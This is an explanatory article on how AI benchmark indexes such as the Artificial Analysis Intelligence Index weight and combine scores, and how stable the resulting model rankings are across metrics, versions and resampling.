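FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15% in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46% to 28% on FrontierCode, which adds 2.7 points to its lead on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science it won by 59% to 13%, which adds 6.9 points. Terminal-Bench-Science therefore contributes about two and a half times as much as FrontierCode to the gap between these two models.

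A saturated benchmark has almost no effective weight. GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.68%. With a weight of 10%, the test adds almost ten points to each model's total but separates them by only 0.02 points.

Changing a benchmark's metric changes its effective weight in an index, even if its stated weight stays the same. On APEX-Accounting, the best and worst of the nine models were 32 points apart on the mean criterion score but only 9.3 points apart on all-pass pass@1. If the benchmark had a 10% weight, those gaps would be 3.2 and 0.9 index points. A stricter metric can also widen the gap between models. On MCP-Atlas, where the lenient cutoff was close to saturation, Muse Spark led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 5.5 points at a cutoff of 0.50 and by 16.2 points at 0.90.

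The hallucination rate has only 5% of the weight in the Intelligence Index, but a large difference in it can still decide a close ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that matched Astra on everything else but had a rate of 4% would score 2.75 points higher, which is more than Astra's two-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon (62 to 60).

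This component also rewards abstaining. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would have zero accuracy and a zero hallucination rate, so it would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy.

### Putting Elo ratings on the same scale

AA-Briefcase scores models with Elo, a rating system that comes from chess, rather than with a percentage. Judge models compare two models' work on the same task and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation, and a statistical procedure turns these wins and losses into a rating. The rating also includes each model's rubric results, which Artificial Analysis converts into simulated matches. On the standard Elo scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

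To fit the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis uses the rule

x = (Elo - 500)/2000

and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 100/2000 = 0.05 to x, and at a weight of 15% it moves the index by 0.75 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October 2026, 1812, which gives x = 0.656 and 9.8 index points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which the company fixes at 1000 to anchor the scale, gets 3.75 points.

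The 2000 in the formula is a choice that matters as much as the 15% weight. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1000 instead, every 100 Elo points would be worth 1.5 index points, and AA-Briefcase would have twice the influence on the scores of models that stayed within the limits. The company says it may adjust these parameters as models improve. Changing how it fits the ratings can also affect the index. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed only the fitting method, and the order of the models stayed largely the same, but the ratings used in the index shifted.

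An Elo rating also differs from the other scores because it is relative. If two models both produce reports that no client would accept, one still wins the comparison. The rubric part of the rating reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Different models with the same total

An arithmetic mean lets a model make up for a poor score on one benchmark with a good score on another. Suppose model A scores 90 on a lenient test and 10 on a strict one, while model B scores 80 and 18. With equal weights, A averages 50 and B averages 49. A ranks higher even though B succeeds on the strict test almost twice as often, because A's ten-point lead on the lenient test outweighs B's eight-point lead on the strict one.

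The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root:

A: √(90 × 10) = 30

B: √(80 × 18) ≈ 38

B now ranks first under the geometric mean. The geometric mean equals the arithmetic mean when all the scores are the same and is lower otherwise, so it is the stricter of the two.

Real totals can combine very uneven scores. In a gallery of language-model architectures, Raschka (2026) splits the index into its four categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but would rank above Mistral if the index used the geometric mean, which is 23.7 for Mistral's four scores.

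Raschka warns against rebuilding the official total from these category scores. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, while the rating on the model's page can change later. Still, the four Mistral scores average 26.05. The claim that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science is harder to support, because 60% of the knowledge work score comes from the Elo formula, and a different divisor would change that score.

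The two leading models at the launch of version 5 had nearly the same total and different strengths. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a total of 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. It also published both models' scores on four evaluations that make up half of the index:

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Effect on Opus's lead, in index points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
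| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | -0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | +0.4 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 72% | -1.1 |

Astra is ahead by 0.7 points on this half of the index, so Opus's overall lead must come from the other half. A physics group would probably prefer Astra, although its 11-point lead on CritPt is only about four questions out of 40. Astra's 72% was also measured at high effort, while the other scores in the table are for maximum effort. On HLE-Diamond, both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right, and Opus leads because it got 58% of the knowledge questions right, against 50% for Astra.

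Six models led at least one of the nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a total of 46, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. A model with a lower total can even score higher on one of the most heavily weighted tests. According to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a total of 32, scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, while Gemini 4 Argon, with a total of 50, scored 25.7%. The difference on FrontierCode is only about three tasks in 132, but a buyer who looked only at the totals would expect Gemini to be far ahead.

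A rising total can also hide a decline in one skill. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. But it scored three points lower on the company's separate Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left out more key facts when answering questions about software projects.

### What happened when the index changed

Artificial Analysis often revises its index. Each revision is a natural experiment because the rule for combining scores changes while many of the models stay the same.

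Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, since the best models had nearly mastered them. Their replacements were AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, a test in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for office jobs. The new totals come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* and the old ones from Aigazine, a small news site:

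| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high effort) | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high effort) | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

Gemini 3 Pro fell from a tie for first place to third, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed it. Gemini still beat Claude on some of the new measures, scoring 9.1% against 4.6% on CritPt and 54% against 43% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But Gemini's hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 58% for Claude, and Claude came second on GDPval-AA with a rating of 1399, just behind GPT-5.2 with 1428. The three models' totals are so close that different weights could easily have kept the old order.

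In an August 2026 revision that changed only the grading, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the three judge models that graded HLE, AA-Omniscience and a long-document test with a single newer one. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

Changing the tests had a much larger effect a month later. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra at 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The company released version 4.2 of its index the next day and version 4.3 on 7 September. Neither model had changed, but both scored 53 in version 4.3, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

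Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and removed GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called saturated. Version 4.3 replaced an older Terminal-Bench with Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a customer-service test with AutomationBench. The four added benchmarks made up 40% of the index's weight in version 4.3. It is unclear which of them closed the gap between Fable and Astra.

Artificial Analysis updated its index in the week of a major launch, which could look suspicious. The company said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent launches, and that models were now improving too fast to wait any longer. In a post archived by The Code, it added that each change was justified on its own merits. All four new tests are harder or more realistic than the ones they replaced, which supports that account.

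Version 5, in October, made larger changes. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, the scientific coding test SciCode and the long-document test AA-LCR, and added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science at 15% each. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond and updated CritPt and AA-Omniscience. New tests make up 30% of version 5, revised tests 35%, and tests carried over from version 4.3 the remaining 35%.

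The leader didn't change. Claude Opus 5.5 had been first with 58 points in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and it was first with 58 points again in version 5. Below it, the order of Fable 5.1 and Astra seems to have reversed:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1.1 (3 September) | 66 | 61 |
| 4.3 (7 September) | 53 | 53 |
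| 5.0 (27 October) | 55 or less | 57 |

The last figure for Fable is inferred from the version 5 announcement, which doesn't include Fable's total but lists Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (55) as the top three.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell much further behind. The best of them had trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and trailed by 12 in version 5. Four evaluations account for nearly all of that 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

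| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (revised) | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

One possible explanation is that open-weight developers had trained on public test questions, and the private tests in version 5 exposed this. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45% in version 4.3. But Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public. A simpler explanation is that the new tests are harder and the leading closed models are further ahead on hard tasks than on easy ones. The two explanations are hard to separate because new public tests have also had less time to leak into training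 data.

Version 5 also widened the gap between a single model's scores at different effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between its lowest and highest effort in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap doubled from 10 to 20 points. Comparing two models at unequal effort settings therefore produces a larger error in version 5 than in version 4.3.

Totals from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 61 to 53 in four days and its later rise to 57 are not evidence that the model changed. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.

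### Other ways to combine the scores

The two example models show how much depends on the method of combining scores. Model A scored 90 and 10, and model B scored 80 and 18:

| Method | Model A | Model B | First place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 49 | A |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 38 | B |
| Divide by the best score on each test, then average | 78 | 94 | B |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
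| Average log-odds | 0.00 | -0.07 | A |

One clear advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying every model's score on one benchmark by the same number doesn't change the ranking. If an evaluator doubled every score on the strict test, say by counting each success as two points, the arithmetic mean would put B ahead by 58 to 55. The geometric mean would raise both totals by the same factor and keep their order. This matters because the scale of a benchmark score is often arbitrary, as with the Elo formula.

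The main weakness of the geometric mean is that a score of zero on one benchmark makes the whole index zero. On APEX-Accounting, five of the nine models had a pass^8 of zero, so an index that included this metric could not rank those five. Scores just above zero are also a problem, because going from one success to two on a very strict test raises the geometric mean as much as going from 40% to 80% on another test with the same weight.

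Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scales altogether. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the index is the average of a model's ranks. This discards the size of every gap, so a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 30. The order of two models can also depend on a third. Suppose model C scores 85 on the lenient test and 5 on the strict one:

| | Lenient test | Strict test | Average rank |
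| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 (1st) | 10 (2nd) | 1.5 |
| Model B | 80 (3rd) | 18 (1st) | 2 |
| Model C | 85 (2nd) | 5 (3rd) | 2.5 |

A is now ahead of B. If C had scored 70 and 15 instead, B would be ahead, with an average rank of 1.5 to A's 2. A developer could therefore change the order of two rival models by submitting a mediocre model of its own.

Item response models take the difficulty of each benchmark into account. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, works this way. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

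expected score = 1/(1 + e^(-α × (θ - D)))

Here θ is the model's overall capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer program estimates all of these numbers together from the published scores, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with capability influence the estimate of θ more than benchmarks whose scores hardly follow the general pattern.

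Suppose that α is 1 for both example tests, and that D is 0 for the lenient test and 3 for the strict one. Rearranging the formula gives the capability that each score implies:

θ = D + log(score/(1 - score))

Model A's 90% on the lenient test implies a capability of 2.20, and its 10% on the strict test implies 0.80, for an average of 1.50. Model B's scores imply 1.39 and 1.48, for an average of 1.43. The Epoch index fits the curve instead of averaging, so its result would differ slightly. A stays narrowly ahead because log-odds give weight to changes near both ends of the scale. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures but has little effect on the geometric mean.

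The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. B fits this assumption well because its two scores imply nearly the same θ, but A doesn't, and the final estimate doesn't show the difference. A benchmark that measures something separate, such as how readily a model abstains, would probably get a shallow curve and have little influence. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights, so it can give weight to hallucinations even if they have little to do with the other scores.

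### Missing scores

Few models have results on every benchmark, and the treatment of gaps can decide a close ranking. GPT-6 Astra's 42% on FrontierCode contributes 6.3 points to its total of 57. If that score were missing, these would be the options:

| Treatment of the missing score | Total for GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- |
| None needed (the score is known) | 57 |
| Count it as zero | about 51 |
| Leave the test out and rescale the other weights to 100% | about 60 |

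Leaving the test out would put Astra ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which has 58 with all nine tests. Rescaling helps any model whose missing score would have been below its average, so a developer could raise a model's total by not submitting it to the hardest tests. Counting a missing score as zero removes that incentive but lowers the totals of models that nobody has run on every test yet.

An item response model handles missing scores better because it accounts for each test's difficulty. If model B had taken only the strict test, its 18% would imply a capability of 1.48 and a score of about 81% on the lenient test, close to its actual 80%. The method still fails if scores aren't missing at random. If model A had taken only the lenient test, its estimate would be 2.20, far above B's, because it would leave out A's 10% on the strict test.

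Artificial Analysis mostly avoids the problem by running the evaluations itself, and it withholds results affected by persistent technical failures. It is strict with models that can't read images. In HLE-Diamond, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image, and a text-only model receives only the text of those questions but is scored on all 1,000. If it got all 272 wrong, it would lose up to 2.7 index points. This scoring rule is reasonable for an index of general ability, but a user who works only with text would want to know about it.

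The company's model pages sometimes show an estimated total until the company finishes its own tests. Raschka copies these estimates into the gallery. He marks a category as "N/A" if any of its inputs are missing and puts models without a total at the bottom of the list. On 2 November, six days after the launch of version 5, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5 total.

### The case for a single number

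In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described its index as a "synthesis metric" for assessing models and tracking progress. The company acknowledges that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but argues that it compares language models more usefully than any other metric. The company also stresses that it tests all models itself under the same conditions, which is rarely true of the scores developers publish.

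Averaging also reduces noise. A model's score can have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points on CritPt's hard subset, which has only 40 questions, and up to 6 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Many of these errors cancel out in the total, and if they are independent, the eight evaluations other than AA-Briefcase add a standard error of at most about 1.5 points to the index. On that basis, the eight-point gap between Opus 5.5, at 58, and Gemini 4 Argon, at 50, would be easy to detect, but the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra would not.

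A single number also lets buyers compare quality with price. In the version 5 results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost $10.04 per index task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27. The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 and costs $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. With nine separate scores for each model, a buyer would have to decide how to weigh them before asking whether the extra points are worth the money.

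Buyers with a specific use can weigh them differently, and the company publishes six alternatives. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* combines largely the same evaluations with weights based on how often each ability comes up in a profession:

| Component | Intelligence Index | Legal | Strategy and operations | Engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 25% | 30% | 15% |
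| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 35% | 0% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience, knowledge | 10% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Coding evaluations | 25% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Science evaluations | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The knowledge component of each professional index covers only the subjects relevant to that profession, such as statutes and legal procedure for lawyers. Coding and science make up half of the general index but have no weight in the legal index, which gives a model's tendency to invent answers three times as much weight as the general index does.

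## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of metric

The weights of an index are choices that another evaluator could reasonably make differently, and so are cutoffs, penalties and answer formats. Anyone who has the models' raw outputs can test how much a ranking depends on these choices:

1. Keep every output, together with the settings of the run and the mark for each task, criterion and attempt.
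2. List the scoring rules that a real user could prefer, and score the same outputs under each one.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the resulting rankings, and note which models enter or leave the top places.
4. Resample the tasks to find the range of ranks that each model could plausibly have under each rule.
5. Report the places that hold under every rule, and describe the others as unsettled.

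It is best to fix the list of scoring rules before looking at any results. Otherwise an evaluator can keep trying rules until a favoured model comes first.

### Re-scoring the same outputs

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, did this with two benchmarks in which coding agents make existing software run faster. GSO has 102 tasks and SWE-fficiency has 498. Both compare the agent's patch with a reference patch from the software project, but they score the comparison differently. GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup to get a ratio r for each task, and takes the harmonic mean of the N ratios:

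score = N/(1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ... + 1/r_N)

A ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards, which gives 28 pairs to compare. Chen and colleagues kept each agent's results and changed only the rule:

| Rankings compared | Spearman's rho | Reversed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSO and SWE-fficiency, each with its own rule | 0.45 | 9 of 28 |
| Both benchmarks with the GSO rule | 0.76 | 6 of 28 |
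| Both benchmarks with the SWE-fficiency rule | 0.24 | 11 of 28 |

Scoring both benchmarks with the GSO rule removes some of the disagreement between their rankings, so part of it came from the scoring and the rest from the tasks and the agents' results on them. Scoring both with the SWE-fficiency rule increases the disagreement, because a few very low scores can dominate a harmonic mean. An agent that matches the reference on 497 tasks and gets the minimum of 0.001 on another has an overall score of 498/(497 + 1000) = 0.33. Across the eight agents, the ten worst tasks make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the harmonic mean's denominator.

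One task accounts for a third of that sum for Claude Opus 4.5, the official leader. Without that task, the agent's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell to third, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. They don't argue that 0.5 is the right minimum. A company that cannot tolerate a single severe slowdown might well prefer the original rule, but the ranking under that rule depends mostly on such slowdowns.

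### Resampling the tasks

A ranking would come out slightly differently on another set of similar tasks. The bootstrap estimates how differently by treating the existing tasks as a sample of all the tasks that the benchmark's authors could have written. Suppose two models attempt five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong |
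| 4 | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | right |
| Score | 60% | 40% |

To make one resample, draw five tasks at random and put each one back before the next draw. Some tasks will come up twice and others not at all. If the draws are tasks 5, 1, 5, 2 and 3, model A gets two right and model B gets three, so B leads. A computer repeats this thousands of times and records the ranks. In this example, A leads in 62% of resamples, B leads in 19%, and they tie in the other 19%. (Five tasks are far too few for a real bootstrap, but the steps are the same with 500.)

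Each draw has to take a whole row of the table. Models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so drawing tasks separately for each model would make the gap between them look noisier than it is.

With more than two models, each model's rank interval is the middle 95% of its ranks across the resamples. Evaluators can use the same resamples to test whether two models, A and B, change order between metrics. They score every resample with both metrics and count how often A leads under the first and B under the second. If this happens in at least 95% of resamples, the change of order is unlikely to be due to chance.

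In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a variant of the bootstrap on 173 agents that had attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The ordinary bootstrap can mislead when models are almost tied, so they drew only 268 tasks per resample, which probably makes their intervals a little wide. Two agents tied for first place at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of resamples, and third-placed TRAE came first in 26%. Both leaders' 80% rank intervals run from 1st to 6th.

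Xu and colleagues grouped 13 agents into a top tier because their rank intervals all include 6th place. With 99% intervals, the tier grows to 29 agents. The top tier includes the two agents that swapped the lead when Yu and colleagues re-scored this benchmark with tougher tests, so the original ranking never established which of the two was better.

Ranking also tends to inflate the winner's score, because the model that comes first was often lucky with the tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation at 0.9 points for the two leaders. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. As a check, the researchers picked winners on half the tasks in 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and correcting for the inflation reduced the error to 0.73.

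### Comparing models in pairs

A paired comparison asks whether one particular model is better than another. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks and A leads B by 60 to 54:

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 4 | 36 |

Only the 14 tasks on which the models differ help show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen 18% of the time. A six-point lead on this benchmark could therefore easily be luck. Comparing the models task by task still helps a lot, because it gives the gap a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 7.0 if we treat the two scores as unrelated.

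Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals from such tests. They compare every pair of models and count the significant differences:

best plausible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst plausible rank = number of models - number that are significantly worse

If 2 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 14 are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from 3rd to 6th. With this many tests, some will look significant by chance, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k - 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They can also require a minimum difference, such as two percentage points, so that trivial gaps don't count.

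The width of the intervals depends on what the evaluator treats as one unit. Neuhof and Benjamini had results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 question-prompt combinations as a unit, the intervals separated the models clearly. When they treated each subject as a unit, the intervals overlapped, and three models could plausibly rank fourth. The first analysis applies only to this exact set of questions and prompts. The second is usually more useful because it estimates how the models would rank on new subjects.

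### Why the order changed

A ranking can change by chance when the metric changes, especially if the new metric is strict and few attempts succeed. On APEX-Accounting, the leader's pass^8 of 2.6% came from about four tasks, one more than its closest rivals solved. If the leader's four tasks and a rival's three don't overlap, the leader falls behind in about 28% of resamples and ties in another 14%.

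One way to check for noise is to split the tasks into two random halves, rank the models on each half with the strict metric, and calculate the rank correlation. The correlation is then calculated again with the strict metric on one half and the lenient metric on the other. If the two correlations are about equal, there is no sign that the metrics measure different things. The single-attempt rankings of Hariri and colleagues varied so much that noise alone might explain a tau of about 0.8 between two single-attempt metrics.

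In other cases the metrics measure different things, and more data won't make their rankings agree. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generating systems. The altered systems dropped almost to the bottom under edit distance, which counts every extra character. Pairwise comparisons record only whether one output is closer to the reference than another, and the rankings based on them stayed largely the same. Edit distance is the better choice here for a user who can't accept one garbled text in twenty.

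*The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) describes a near-complete reversal in the ranking of models that predict how cells respond to drugs. A simple linear model looked best under a stand-in metric, but the deep-learning models moved ahead under the contest's official metric, which put more weight on the genes that a drug affects.

The third possibility is that the models ran under different conditions, which re-scoring cannot detect. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranked 18 models by how formulaic their writing is. It accessed 11 models through the developers' own services and the other seven through resellers or another route. Resellers can use different default settings, and the models at both ends of the ranking came through resellers. Some outputs were also missing, mostly from two models. Using only the tasks with complete results left the two ends in place but moved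 seven models in the middle.

The computer used for testing can also turn a success into a failure, because the speedups being measured can be tiny. Chen and colleagues ran the reference patches of SWE-Perf, a third benchmark for speeding up software, 12 times on four types of machine. Only 11 of 140 patches met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup every time, and the median patch changed the running time by just 0.03%.

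### How well recent rankings held up

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own when the question asks for one or the other. Their score combines three measures with weights of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. These are the change in first-person wording, the change in the share of sentences that express an opinion, and the change in the answer's overall meaning. A multiplier then raises the score of models that take consistent positions. They ranked eight models again under other rules:

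| Scoring rule | Kendall's tau with the published ranking | First place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.93 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| No multiplier for consistency | 0.86 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Opinion sentences only | 0.79 | Gemma-3-27B |
| First-person wording only | 0.64 | Gemma-3-27B |
| Overall meaning only | 0.21 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The same four models took the top four places under every rule that combined the measures, and tau was at least 0.86 for those rules. The order of the top three depended on the rule, and the bootstrap intervals for those three models overlap, so Liu and Ren don't name a winner.

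This test was fairly easy to pass, because reweighting the measures could not have changed the ranking much. The first two measures rank the models almost identically (rho = 0.95), and the third varies so little between models that its weight hardly matters. The intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because each model answered each prompt only once.

The *SlopBench* ranking is less stable. Its score combines excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and stock phrases. Roongta and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights, and none of them kept the full order of the 18 models, though a single swap between two nearly tied models is enough to change that order. The two ends of the ranking were more stable. Mistral Large had the most formulaic writing in 97% of the draws, and Kimi K2.6 had the least formulaic in 58%.

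Resampling the tasks gave similar results. Only Mistral Large had a 95% rank interval that covered a single place. DeepSeek V4 Pro could have ranked anywhere from 8th to 18th, mainly because three of its replies to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70 words were each more than 2,000 words long.

The company behind *SlopBench* also publishes a ranking of the same models on its website, where visitors' votes make up 40% of the score. The rho between the two rankings is only 0.21. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the worst of the 18 on the website but tenth worst in the paper.

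Close scores in the middle of a table are a common reason for such movement. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on German tasks for public administration and checked which neighbours in the ranking had separate 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Neighbouring pairs with separate intervals | Models in the top tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarisation | 7 of 38 | 1 |
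| Question answering | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 1 of 38 | 7 |

Paired tests would probably separate more neighbouring models, but the middle of the ranking also shifted when the prompt changed. Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 of the models three versions of a summarisation prompt, and some moved by up to seven places on the overall score. A score change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to move a model several places, but the strong and weak groups stayed apart.

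They also found that weighting each dataset by its size would make the ranking more precise, cutting the top tier in question answering from 16 models to 4. They kept equal weights because the large datasets are mostly public, and their own smaller datasets better fit the work of German officials.

The largest disagreement comes from *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, October 2026), which ranked six small Norwegian base models under two evaluation setups. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The two rankings had a tau of -0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. The models differed only in their training data, so a developer would have picked different data depending on the setup. The setups differ in five choices, including the metric and the question format, so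 the reversal cannot be attributed to the metric alone.

To find the most reliable evaluation setup, Qian and colleagues looked for scores that rise steadily during training, lie well above random guessing and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. On 26 models with two billion parameters each, the probability of the correct answer won 93% of the comparisons between setups that differed only in their metric, while accuracy won 6%. On three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy probably becomes more useful once models get a good share of the answers right. Qian and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for the best setup, and that a setup could meet all three criteria and still measure a narrow skill.

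Some rankings barely change when the scoring method does. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics. Taking the median instead, or giving equal weight to the metrics scored by judge models and those calculated by a program, only swapped eighth and ninth place.

A competition for AI agents had the opposite result. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the official winner stayed first under only 44% of the alternative ways to combine the scores, and that the average tau was 0.61.

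The top of a ranking can also change while the rest stays mostly the same. *AI Cartography* (2026) used a statistical model to separate general ability from noise in leaderboard scores. The new ranking correlated with the original (rho = 0.86). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in that group.

### Which metric best predicts usefulness

A ranking that holds across metrics can still be a poor guide to which model is most useful, and there is little evidence on how well rankings reflect usefulness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, notes that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, as measures of the abilities they are meant to test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the link between academic scores and practical usefulness as relatively unexplored. The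 position paper *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that success on benchmarks is often a weak sign of real-world value.

Most of the evidence concerns agreement with human judgment. The most direct test of scoring choices is in *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of the Chinese search service Yuanbao. People chose the better of two sets of search results for 2,000 queries, and a model scored the same sets. The model agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. For this product, the choice of criteria mattered far more than their weights. Removing the criteria that penalise faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points, whereas giving every criterion the same weight lowered it by only 0.3 points, or about six queries.

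Scores with gates can also match human judgment. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests agents that build engineering simulations, and its evaluator includes a qualification gate. On 30 outputs, its scores correlated with the average of two experts' ratings at a rho of 0.94, while the two experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.87. The comparison covers only one scoring rule, so it doesn't show whether the gate helped. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) reports that its rubric for image descriptions ranks five models in the same order as human votes on Vision Arena. Five models are too few to show how well the rubric ranks models of similar quality.

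Human votes can also be an unreliable check on a ranking. Roongta and colleagues compared their scores with 2,914 games on their website, in which visitors picked the more formulaic of two texts, and found almost no correlation (rho = -0.07). They then simulated votes on 18 equally good models, and the simulated ratings spread out nearly as much as the real ones, so the votes could neither confirm nor contradict the ranking.

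Rankings based on larger collections of votes can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 75 of 49,938 comparisons could change the top ranks on Chatbot Arena data judged by a model. The removed comparisons were chosen for their influence, so this is close to a worst case.

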